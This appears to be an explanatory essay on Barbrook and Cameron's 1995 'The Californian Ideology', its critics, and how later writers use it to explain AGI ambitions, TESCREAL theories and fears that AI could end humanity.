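# The Californian Ideology as an explanation of AGI ambitions and AI-risk worldviews

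## What did "The Californian Ideology" argue in 1995?

*The Californian Ideology* (1995) is an essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught media at the University of Westminster in London. It argues that the politics of Silicon Valley in the first years of the web blended hippie libertarianism, free-market economics and faith in technology. It traces these views to the working lives of the well-paid technical people who held them. *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) calls the name a buzzword that critics of the tech industry had used for almost thirty years.

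Some of those critics have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some of the people closest to that work regard AGI as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The critics argue that both the ambition and the fear owe much to Silicon Valley's politics. Barbrook has made part of this argument himself. In 2023 he told Nathan Schneider, in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that the ideology was starting over in AI and cryptocurrency, with the old mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs.

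"The Californian Ideology" relies heavily on two terms from social theory. Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and decides what society becomes. Ideology critique explains a set of beliefs by the social position and interests of the people who hold them, a method that goes back to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels. Barbrook and Cameron took their title from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*, a polemic against former friends in Berlin. As Barbrook reads that book, it argued that this kind of politics could have appeared only in Germany, not that all Germans of the 1840s thought alike. He and Cameron meant the same about California in the 1990s.

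### A manifesto for a master's course

In his introduction to Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), which reprints the essay, Barbrook dates the idea to an evening in the spring of 1995. Cameron had the latest issue of Wired, the San Francisco magazine for digital enthusiasts, and was losing patience with compatriots who would have fought any sale of the National Health Service but accepted every free-market idea Wired had about the internet. The two men were launching a master's degree in hypermedia, their word for the merger of media, computing and telecommunications, and an attack on Wired would also serve as a manifesto for their research centre. Barbrook says they wrote it with plenty of beer and weed over a few weeks.

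Barbrook and Cameron did no fieldwork for the essay. When Schneider asked what data they had beyond Wired, Barbrook said that getting the course approved, writing its syllabus and raising money for it had left no time for research in the Bay Area. They relied on books and magazines they owned and what they could find online, though Barbrook had spent part of 1981 in California for his doctorate. The essay makes claims about both what Wired promoted and what ordinary chip designers believed and why, but these sources are good evidence for the former and much weaker evidence for the latter.

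"The Californian Ideology" exists in three main versions. Mute, a London arts and politics magazine run by friends of Barbrook and Cameron, printed a short version in September 1995. On 14 December, Geert Lovink posted a version about twice as long to nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture, where it became popular. A revised version appeared in the journal Science as Culture in 1996, according to the publication list in Monoskop's *Richard Barbrook*. Barbrook says this was because academics have to publish in academic journals.

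The Mute text is the blunter of the first two versions. In it, Barbrook and Cameron describe the ideology as a dream of "a digital nirvana inhabited solely by liberal psychopaths", and their only evidence against the free-market story is state funding. For the nettime version, they dropped that phrase, added a history of the 1960s and a set of notes, and credited hobbyists as well as the state.

### Hippies, free marketeers and McLuhan

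The history in the longer text begins on 15 May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police to clear hippie protesters out of People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment. Barbrook and Cameron use the raid to show how far apart the two sides were. Reagan's followers wanted unfettered private enterprise and backed the war in Vietnam, while the hippies opposed the war and wanted a social revolution at home. The essay's main question is how "squares and hippies" came to share an ideology in less than thirty years.

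"The Californian Ideology" traces the ideology partly to Marshall McLuhan, a media theorist who taught in the 1960s that electronic media would by their nature break the power of big business and big government. While some hippies wanted to return to nature, others tried to fulfill McLuhan's promise through community radio stations, video collectives and home-brew computer clubs. They expected an "electronic agora", a virtual place where everyone could speak without fear of censorship, and thought it would lead to direct democracy everywhere else.

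Conservatives also adopted this promise. From the 1970s, writers such as Alvin Toffler and Ithiel de Sola Pool argued that the new media would bring back the economic liberalism of an earlier America. The left and the right therefore both assumed that the technology would determine the outcome, but they expected opposite outcomes.

Meanwhile, the radicals lost. Barbrook and Cameron attribute the defeat to state repression and what they call cultural co-option, and they think the ideology reflects the consequences of that defeat. Its adherents kept the personal freedoms the hippies had won but gave up the struggle for a different society.

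### The virtual class

Barbrook and Cameron place these people in the "virtual class," a term they borrow from Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein's *Data Trash* (1994). The class includes engineers, computer scientists, video-game developers and other skilled media workers, along with some entrepreneurs. The original theory seems to portray the class more as bosses. In *Global Algorithm 1.4*, an essay in the journal CTheory, its chief executives and consultants tell everyone else "Adapt or you're toast." Barbrook and Cameron focus more on the employees.

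"The Californian Ideology" argues that a technology company can automate or subcontract much of its work but still depends on a few people who can invent new products. It cannot replace them with machines or discipline them on an assembly line, so it hires them on fixed-term contracts. They earn well and have considerable control over where and how fast they work, but they have no guarantee of another contract. Because they lack the hippies' free time, work becomes their main route to self-fulfilment.

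These workers hear about two futures. In one, which the essay attributes to Howard Rheingold, a writer on virtual communities, people online give information away freely, and this "gift economy" eventually replaces both corporations and big government. In the other, which Wired took from Toffler and Newt Gingrich, the Republican House Speaker, every member of the virtual class can become an entrepreneur in an electronic marketplace while the nation-state withers. They cannot both come true, because corporations disappear in the first and multiply in the second. Barbrook and Cameron say that the ideology's followers believe in both anyway and criticise neither.

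"The Californian Ideology" argues that technological determinism helps unite the left and the right, because people don't have to choose between futures if technology will decide the outcome. Hostility to the state also unites them. The left disliked the government for funding the arms industry, the right disliked it for interfering with markets, and each could agree with the other's complaint.

One weakness is that the essay's examples of the two visions are mostly different people, and at least one of them criticised the other side's vision. In an email in Elon University's archive, Louis Rossetto, the co-founder and editor of Wired, defended making readers of its website register and called the idea that the net was or could ever be a gift economy "the real nonsense in this discussion". A coalition of people who disagree needs less explaining than a class that believes two contradictory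 things.

### What the free-market story leaves out

Barbrook and Cameron argue that the free-market story is false before asking why people believe it, so their case does not rest on sociology.

"The Californian Ideology" points out that the internet's development depended almost entirely on the federal government for its first twenty years, through the military and the universities. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Public money paid for the irrigation, highways and universities that made California liveable, and decades of orders for missiles and electronics sustained its high-tech firms. When Japanese companies threatened the American microchip market, California's libertarian computer capitalists joined a state-sponsored cartel without qualms. Amateurs also contributed to the technology. Hobbyists invented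 the personal computer, and students wrote one of the first programs for real-time conferencing because they wanted to play fantasy games over a network.

The essay counts Charles Babbage's Difference Engine as the first computer and cites the British government's grant for it (£17,470 in the longer text, £517,470 in the Mute version). This is a weak example of the benefits of public investment, because Babbage never finished the machine. The other examples are enough to refute the claim that entrepreneurs built the net by themselves. But they don't show that governments should direct future development, since a libertarian could accept them all and still oppose state involvement from now on.

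Barbrook and Cameron give two reasons why people in the industry believe the ideology. The simpler one is financial. If the industry admitted how much public funding it had received, it would find it harder to resist higher taxes for health care, housing and schools. The second reason, which is central to the essay, is that the ideology reconciles two conflicting attitudes within the virtual class. Its members cannot challenge the market, because they live from contract to contract, but they also resent anyone in authority who encroaches on their autonomy. If the market leads to freedom and the state is the only obstacle, they can accept the market and still resent authority. The essay calls this a "mystical resolution" of the conflict.

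Put generally, the argument is that a belief spreads through a class because it reconciles the contradictions of that class's working life. If so, people doing the same work on secure salaries should feel less need of the belief, and people in quite different trades should be slower to adopt it. Barbrook and Cameron tested neither prediction. Cameron was annoyed with his English friends, London internet pioneers whom Barbrook remembers as Guardian readers who opposed privatising public utilities and talked like Wired only when the subject was the internet. Their jobs may have made them receptive, or they may simply have been reading Wired, which suggests how hard the predictions would be to test. Barbrook also told Schneider that the essay had left implicit how the collapse of the Soviet Union removed any visible alternative to capitalism. That would have strengthened faith in markets even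 among people who had never worked on a fixed-term contract.

### Jefferson and Minitel

Wired and its allies often promised a "Jeffersonian democracy" in cyberspace. Barbrook and Cameron respond that Thomas Jefferson owned nearly 200 people. He believed liberty rested on private property, so he proposed giving every American at least 50 acres, but he also believed people could be property. They see the same arrangement in 1990s California, where the virtual class enjoyed its freedom while poorly paid, non-union workers assembled the chips in unhealthy factories and telephone companies passed over poor neighbourhoods. They also discuss white Californians' fear of an "underclass", artificial intelligence, which they interpret as a wish for obedient mechanical slaves, and the Extropians, a Californian movement that hoped to overcome the limits of the human body. They end by calling the ideology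 pessimistic as well as optimistic.

Barbrook and Cameron's proposed alternative drew on Minitel, a text-based online service that France's state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave a free terminal to anyone willing to do without a paper phone directory, which attracted enough users for commercial and community services to survive. Millions of people were soon using it to book tickets, flirt and organise politically. Barbrook and Cameron wanted Europe to build its networks in the same spirit, with a mixed economy of public money, private firms and amateur effort. They conceded that Minitel's technology was already dated. In 2023 Barbrook also conceded that it would have been really difficult to get all the national telephone monopolies to cooperate, which extending Minitel across Europe would have required.

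### The first replies

Rossetto replied in Mute in 1996, accusing Barbrook and Cameron of "profound ignorance" of economics. He argued that Europe had already tried the mixed economy they proposed. By his account, companies such as Siemens and Philips had joined with bureaucrats to spend tax money on technology projects that were nearly all disasters, while high taxes slowed the spread of technology by leaving people with less to spend on it. This objection seriously weakens the proposal, because one successful French network is little evidence for a Europe-wide policy. It does not affect the essay's account of American subsidies.

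The essay describes Rossetto himself well. In an interview with David Hudson later that year, *What Kind of Libertarian?* (1996), he declared state power impotent, reaffirmed Wired's belief in Jeffersonian democracy in cyberspace and advised the left to "stop fighting the inevitable". He said that blaming Wired for its message was like blaming the weatherperson for the weather, which is a clear statement of technological determinism. But he also counted telephone and media companies that wanted to keep their monopolies as enemies of freedom, and he traced his views to left-libertarians who came before Marx, so he was not quite the corporate mouthpiece that critics took him for.

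Hudson, who ran the web journal Rewired, agreed with most of the essay. But in June 1996 he objected that it treated Wired's outlook as that of everyone who held power in the wired world, when many ideologies were at work there. The objection applies to the essay's method, since two authors working from Wired had little means of finding out who disagreed with the magazine.

The designer Celia Pearce, who worked in the industry, replied in March 1996. According to the reading notes in Geo Barcan's *Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron*, Pearce immediately recognised the virtual class as independent contractors who were free to come and go, well paid and acutely workaholic. She also agreed that the industry preferred to forget its military side, saying that for every Apple in California there was a Lockheed. But she disputed the starting date. She argued that California had drawn pioneers and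 gold-diggers since the gold rush, including through the film industry, and that in America making money had always come before politics. If she is right, the hippies gave an old outlook a new style, and People's Park explains much less than the essay claims.

In Salon's *Smashing the state* (1997), Gary Kamiya granted that "The Californian Ideology" made "telling points" but called its claim about race "ludicrous". He meant the passage in which white Californians, frightened by the Los Angeles riots, turn to machines as more reliable slaves. His ridicule is a weak argument against the passage, but the essay offers little evidence for it. The essay documents segregation, an anti-immigrant election campaign and the industry's place in the Republican coalition, none of which shows what motivated the people who designed the machines.

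Kamiya also had other explanations for libertarianism's appeal. The most awkward for Barbrook and Cameron is that government often is inept, and people in a fast-moving business are well placed to notice. A belief learned from experience can be explained without a class contradiction. He added that many of these libertarians had succeeded in business and found it less wicked than they had once assumed, and that the idea had a futuristic charm because no libertarian state had ever existed.

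Later historians judged the essay more favorably. In *That Deep Romantic Chasm* (1999), Thomas Streeter studied the careers of Stewart Brand and Theodor Nelson, two heroes of computer culture, and said that the results confirmed and elaborated the essay's argument. Kevin Kelly, the Wired editor whom the essay mocks for equating the market's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution, wrote in *The California Ideology* (2011) that he had first thought the ideology imaginary but had grown "more sympathetic to its reality".

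The fullest test came from the historian Fred Turner, whose *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows Brand and his associates from the Whole Earth Catalog, a 1960s handbook of tools for people setting up communes, to Wired. Turner's history confirms the link between the counterculture and the magazine, but it separates two groups that Barbrook and Cameron had treated as one. The New Left wanted to change society through politics. The New Communalists, from whom Wired descended, wanted to leave politics behind and use the right tools to change themselves. Barbrook accepts the correction and calls his own version "broad brush" beside Turner's, noting that the catalog was silent on the war in Vietnam and had nothing about trade unions. Turner's distinction makes the fusion much less bizarre than it looked in 1995. Barbrook and Cameron had used a political defeat to explain why radicals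 accepted the market, but many of the people who mattered most to Wired had never been that kind of radical.

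## How do critics use it to explain the drive to build AGI?

Critics use three arguments to connect the Californian Ideology to AGI. First, they trace people and money from the Extropians to the founders of today's AI companies. Second, they argue that AI executives now write much as Wired did, as if progress were inevitable and technology could replace politics. Third, they point to class interest, examining who gains when people believe in AGI. Each argument needs its own evidence, since any of them could be right while the others are wrong.

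### The Golem and the living machines

Barbrook and Cameron themselves discuss AI in a section of their essay titled "Cyborg Masters and Robot Slaves". They begin with Thomas Jefferson's estate at Monticello, where a dumb waiter brought food from the kitchen to the dining room and spared Jefferson from facing the slaves he depended on. They think white Californians want AI to serve the same purpose, as a loyal mechanical slave. They call it a Golem, after the clay servant of Jewish legend, and describe it as having earth-coloured skin and insides made of sand.

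*The Californian Ideology*'s comparison of robots to slaves is polemical. Its only reference for the comparison is to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and it cites nobody who worked on AI. But it also argues that machines can store or amplify labour, while people will always have to invent, build and maintain them, so nobody can have slavery without slaves. AGI would test this argument, because a system that could do most intellectual work could also do most of the inventing. The more modest claim that AI hides human labour has better support. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts a 2023 Time report that Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters for as little as $1.32 an hour.

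The section also discusses the "post-human", which Barbrook and Cameron describe as the virtual class's social privilege in biological form. The hippies had seen self-development as part of changing society, but Barbrook and Cameron say the virtual class pursues it alone, through therapy and exercise. They say the Extropians go furthest, hoping to leave the body behind and become living machines. They call the Extropians a cult and compare them to the tycoons in William Gibson's novels who expect their money to make them immortal. They refer readers to the movement's FAQ for its views but don't quote it. They raise a fair question about who could afford to become post-human but do very little to answer it.

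In the essay, AI is either a servant or a way to escape the body. Barbrook and Cameron never consider a machine more capable than its owner, which is how AGI's builders now imagine it, so critics who use the essay to explain AGI have had to add that idea themselves.

### From the Extropian mailing list to DeepMind

The Extropians are the obvious place to look for a line of descent from the Californian Ideology to the drive to build AGI. Max More and Tom Morrow started their magazine, Extropy, in 1988, and the first issue listed libertarian politics among its topics, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. An email list followed in 1991 and attracted thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another Extropian. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* describes their discussions as ranging from dropping acid and polyamory to physics and space exploration, with a particular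 concern for cryptography. The Extropians combined on one mailing list the outlooks of Barbrook and Cameron's hippies and free marketeers, who were mostly different people. This makes them a better example of the fusion than most of those in Barbrook and Cameron's essay.

Some people close to this movement later helped to create the field of AGI. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the Extropians as California-centred futurists who wanted every technology as fast as possible and hoped to get rid of governments. In 2007 Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI. Globaia says Shane Legg suggested the term to him, though AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates its coinage to 1997. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, with early money from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis had approached Thiel at his Californian mansion after a conference on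 the "Singularity", the moment when self-improving AI would leave humans unable to control events. Thiel also gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute. Globaia also lists the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, under Extropianism.

These links are real, but they don't show that the Extropians' politics carried over into AGI development. DeepMind's founders set up in London, and Google bought the company in 2014. The ambition is also older than the movement. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field, written before the hippie counterculture existed, already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. But the Extropians can help explain why a few rich people paid for AGI research in the 2000s, when most researchers still avoided the subject.

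Critics sometimes draw the connection more loosely than this evidence allows. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* describes the "techno-hipsters" who took up transhumanism in coastal California in the late 1980s, then applies Barbrook and Cameron's phrase "Californian Ideology" to them as if it meant the same thing as transhumanism. In the essay, the Extropians are an extreme case of the ideology.

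*MIII. “California Ideology” Among the First Generation* (2005), a post on the theorist Dale Carrico's blog Amor Mundi, is an earlier and narrower application of the essay. It criticises the Cypherpunks, activists who hoped that encryption would put people beyond the reach of the state. Carrico agrees that they ignored how much they owed to public money. He also criticises the journalist Paulina Borsook, who had asked whether libertarians would rather do business in lawless Russia or well-policed California, because he thinks such a contrast risks replacing one fantasy landscape with another. The post doesn't mention transhumanists or AI, but it is indirectly relevant to the descent argument because the Cypherpunks shared the Extropians' interest in cryptography.

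### The TESCREAL theory

The most developed theory of descent comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday in 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements that they treat as one bundle:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits.
- Extropianism is its early libertarian form.
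- Singularitarianism is the expectation that self-improving AI will transform or replace human civilisation.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to uploaded minds and AIs spreading through space.
- Rationalism is a community that grew up around the blog LessWrong and tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the very large number of people who may live in the far future.

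Gebru and Torres claim that this bundle motivates the race to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind the goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One connection is Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres adds an earlier root, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism.

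According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the movement had written, collected reporting on who funded whom, and used existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that the seven movements share ancestors and members, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes (including a preoccupation with IQ), and rich supporters. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and pay for the work, and they accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views.

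The funding evidence is strongest for the early years. Thiel, Elon Musk and the programmer Jaan Tallinn backed DeepMind. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading funder of effective altruism. Some links are much weaker. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. Investments from outside the bundle were also soon much larger. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023, and commercial interest in the industry's most popular new product can explain that without transhumanism. Believers helped start the AGI companies, but this doesn't show that their beliefs are why companies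 still compete to build AGI.

Gebru and Torres's theory has a separate genealogy from "The Californian Ideology", though it sounds like an update of it. Neither Jaiswal's summary of their paper nor Globaia's 25-entry timeline of the bundle mentions Barbrook and Cameron. The timeline includes California's forced sterilisations, which began in 1909 and continued until 1979, but not People's Park or Wired. Gebru and Torres start with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", and Barbrook and Cameron with the defeat of the New Left and its fusion with the New Right, but both accounts include the Extropians.

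Barbrook and Cameron also disagree with Gebru and Torres about who matters. Barbrook and Cameron wanted to explain the outlook of thousands of skilled employees, while Gebru and Torres focus on a network of philosophers, founders and billionaires. Their theory could be true even if no ordinary engineer had heard of any of the seven movements. In Barbrook and Cameron's account, a kind of working life produces a set of beliefs, whereas in Gebru and Torres's, a set of beliefs produces an industry. If Gebru and Torres are right, different funders with different ideals would have built different AI. Barbrook and Cameron's account implies that the same work under the same conditions would have produced similar beliefs, whoever paid for it.

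### Andreessen's manifesto

Critics can argue that AI companies share the Californian Ideology's ideas without tracing where the companies got them. Schneider (2025) makes this argument in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, saying that AI companies have declared a new era of disrupting everything. He argues that technology has become a replacement for political debate. People admire ride-hailing apps instead of building public transport, and turn to cryptocurrency instead of regulating banks. His main example is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who told the New York Times that the Californian ideology "was real and correct".

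Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) closely matches the essay in several places. He says that more technology can solve every material problem. He describes markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals continuously upward, which combines technological determinism with free-market economics. Like the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that no central planner can know enough to run an economy. He calls his creed "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says that its followers include people of the left and the right. Barbrook and Cameron thought determinism held the Californian Ideology's coalition together in the same way. His list of "patron saints" includes Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly of Wired. His claim that with AI "we are literally making sand think" also recalls the essay's Golem, which is made with sand.

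Andreessen's manifesto fits the Californian Ideology less well in other respects. He says that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Wired's writers thought resisting the future was futile, whereas Andreessen treats it as a crime. He also names enemies, including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". A consistent determinist would have no need to fight them, since they could not stop technological progress, and Andreessen says elsewhere in the manifesto that people are the masters of technology. The manifesto also keeps very little of the counterculture, and has no gift economy or electronic agora.

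Barbrook and Cameron cited a 1995 conference at Warwick University as an example of Europeans imitating the Extropians, but a Californian investor later borrowed from Warwick in turn. Andreessen took the best-known phrase in his 2023 manifesto, the "techno-capital machine", from Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s.

Andreessen has also associated himself with the rival theory. Torres (2023) reported in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that his Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList". He may well have meant it as a provocation. Still, he can serve as an example of both theories, so his manifesto is poor evidence for choosing between them.

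In "The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence", a New York Times essay of June 2023, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov called the faith in AGI "A.G.I.-ism" and described it as an offshoot of neoliberalism, the doctrine that private companies outperform public institutions and that people should adapt to the world as it is. His account leaves out the counterculture. If he is right, the important part of the Californian Ideology was never specific to California. The AI Now Institute makes a related complaint about the supposed inevitability of AGI, arguing that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse not to act on current problems.

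### Fourteen texts by AI executives

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts that influential AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He defines it by four habits: seeing every problem as technical, expecting a single fix, assuming the technological answer is best, and having a nearly religious faith in what technology will do.

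Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as supporting or opposing the doctrine, then calculated each text's adherence and balance. Adherence is the supporting score minus the opposing score. Balance is the smaller of those scores as a percentage of the larger. A text with a supporting score of 40 and an opposing score of 10 has an adherence of 30 and a balance of 25%. High adherence with low balance indicates one-sided advocacy, while adherence near zero with high balance indicates similar amounts of support and opposition. He used adherence and balance to choose passages for closer reading and warns against treating them as measures of what anyone believes.

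The executives disagreed with each other a good deal. Their support for the doctrine generally rose after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, but their positions also moved further apart. A common tactic was to acknowledge a risk and then propose more technology as the answer. These results count against critics who write as though everyone in Silicon Valley thought alike, a mistake David Hudson also found in the original essay.

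The study only partly tests the Californian Ideology, which Pérez-Urbina mentions as one historical expression of his doctrine. The four habits concern only technology, so an executive who wanted the state to build AGI and use it to plan the economy could score as highly as Andreessen, even though Barbrook and Cameron's ideologues would have strongly opposed that plan. The sample is also small, and its 14 texts were written for the public, so they show what executives want people to hear.

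### Should AI make the decisions?

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over the idea of technology replacing politics. In "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect people to give superintelligent AI the power to make decisions, and think people should do so in many cases. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta each defended human control without naming Anthropic. In Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI", Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, though Axios stood by its report. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries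 out a task, such as driving a car.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it wouldn't satisfy Schneider, whose examples are nearly all tasks. Ride-hailing apps began by offering people lifts and ended up setting transport policy, though nobody had voted to let them. But the opinion that Axios attributed to Anthropic's employees is very different from the Californian Ideology. Barbrook and Cameron described people who thought politics unnecessary because nobody needed to be in charge, whereas an AI that makes society's decisions is a central planner. Hayek's objection to central planners is among the ideas Andreessen most admires.

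### Ideas or wages

Barbrook's own remarks on AI mostly concern class. He told Schneider in 2023 that the ideology belongs to a "new labor aristocracy" of techies and designers, and that it rallies them behind big corporations. He thinks it loses its hold when their work becomes routine. App development, for example, is now just another job, and staff at the big game studios have begun to organise. In his view, new technologies such as AI revive the ideology.

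Recent events don't fit this account well. Schneider recalls that during the first Trump administration, well-paid tech workers staged walkouts, formed unions and made their employers drop contracts for surveillance and immigration enforcement. Andreessen was dismayed that employees at companies he had invested in were questioning the for-profit corporation itself. The virtual class was rebelling against the ideology, while an investor wanted to restore it. *Intensification of the Polycrisis and the Rise of a Techno-Oligarchic Ideology* (Vrečko Ilc, 2025) focuses instead on the owners and describes a new far-right ideology whose purpose is to increase their wealth and power. This fits Andreessen better but abandons Barbrook and Cameron's explanation, since billionaires don't depend on one contract after another for their living.

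The industry's hostility to the state has also weakened. American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* describes think tanks in Washington, tech groups that campaign in San Francisco's elections, and a former venture capitalist, JD Vance, as vice president. This is a change even if, as Barbrook and Cameron could reply, Californian libertarians always took the government's money. Those libertarians used to call the state obsolete, and many of them now want to run it.

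Barbrook gave a reason to doubt that AGI fits the Californian Ideology. He told Schneider that driverless cars were about as far from the ideology as one could get, because they need so much computing power that only a big corporate project can build them. AGI now needs far more computing power than a driverless car. In Barbrook's view, the ideology belongs to the moment when techies and hippies are trying out something new in a room together. Schneider asked whether the trick wasn't to make a corporate project look like something else, and Barbrook agreed that this was the next step. He pointed out that Jeff Bezos started Amazon in a garage because Apple had started in one, though Bezos could have afforded an office. OpenAI's beginnings as a nonprofit might have served the same purpose as Bezos's garage, but by Barbrook's test the company has long been a big corporate project.

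Barbrook also denied that ideology creates reality. He called ideology an "epiphenomenon", an effect of economic life with little power of its own. He cited his own master's course, where students learned to criticise the Californian Ideology and then left for dot-com companies that paid extremely high salaries. On this view, Gebru and Torres have cause and effect backwards, as does anyone who uses "The Californian Ideology" to argue that ideology drives the AGI race. Profit and competition would drive the race, and ideology would help people feel good about joining it.

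The timing offers some evidence for both sides. In Pérez-Urbina's small sample, executives became more enthusiastic after ChatGPT had shown how much money there was to make, as Barbrook would expect. But Thiel and Tallinn funded AGI research when it had no product and hardly any respectable supporters. Wages and profits explain that early funding poorly, so it is the strongest evidence that ideas were a cause.

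## Can it also explain the fear that AI will end humanity?

Barbrook and Cameron described optimists, such as Wired's writers, who distrusted the state, but many people who fear AI are pessimists who want governments to control it. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wanted governments to track the chips and, as a last resort, bomb data centres that broke the ban. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, recounts a still more intrusive proposal from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make existential risk an academic subject. To guard against catastrophic inventions, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and state officers could send drones or police to intervene before anyone did harm.

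Near the end of the essay, Barbrook and Cameron call the ideology "a deeply pessimistic and repressive vision of the future". This doesn't resolve the difficulty, because they meant that it was pessimistic about social change. Its followers had given up on the hippies' ecological utopia and weren't even trying to revive the New Deal. Nobody in the essay expects machines to kill anyone. Yudkowsky is something of an optimist about social change, because his plan requires the world's governments to cooperate on an enormous scale.

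### One future, two predictions

In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres argues that the people racing to build AGI and the "doomers" trying to stop them have the same ideals. Torres says both are inspired by the TESCREAL bundle, the group of futurist movements that Torres and Gebru blame for the race. The argument depends on defining "existential risk" to include the loss of humanity's potential, as well as extinction. For Bostrom, fulfilling that potential could include becoming posthuman, colonising space and creating 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If so, the two sides want the same future but disagree about whether AGI will bring it about or destroy it.

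Torres cites a striking Twitter exchange as evidence. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough should survive to form a viable population with a food supply, in which case "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The posthuman ideal clearly matters to him, but people can object to being killed without caring about the stars. Torres agrees that everyone should worry about AGI if it could cause extinction in the ordinary sense.

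Torres then turns from the origins of the fear to whether it is well founded, arguing that the doomers have no plausible account of how AGI could kill everybody. The strength of that argument does not depend on the Extropians' role in the fear's history. Torres also regrets that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have joined the doomers' "bandwagon". If they joined late, after long careers in computer science, the bundle does not explain their fear well.

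Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that optimists and pessimists about AI share a belief in technological determinism. Optimists expect superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in most domains, to solve humanity's problems, while pessimists expect it to threaten humanity's survival. Because both take its arrival for granted, they debate how to align it with human values and don't ask which AI systems people want.

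The charge of determinism is the critics' argument that draws most on "The Californian Ideology", which describes determinism as uniting people with opposite hopes. The charge fits anyone who thinks that AGI is coming regardless and that a careful company should therefore build it. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, though Loi and colleagues cite his Time article as an example of determinism in a "more pessimist tone". He thinks disaster will follow if people build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. But he doesn't think they have to build it, or he would have no reason to ask them to stop.

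### Who benefits from the warnings?

Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and won't matter to anyone if it causes extinction. Longtermism also makes present harms look trivial, since by its arithmetic a 1% chance of affecting a nearly infinite number of future people outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive now. Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research.

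Some of the proposed remedies would be inconvenient for AI companies, even if the risk itself may be convenient for them. Yudkowsky's would put the leading companies out of their main business. Experiments also provide evidence against the claim that warnings distract the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments tested public opinion, so funders and legislators, who have limited money and time, might still be distracted.

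In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues more broadly that promises about AGI attract investment partly because they concern a future too vague for anyone to check, and that frightening predictions work in the same way. He says these predictions make technology leaders look like humanity's guardians and justify leaving control of AGI "in the hands of a few". One of his examples is Worldcoin, Sam Altman's venture offering identity and financial services for a world transformed by AI, which means Altman is selling a remedy for problems that his other company, OpenAI, may create.

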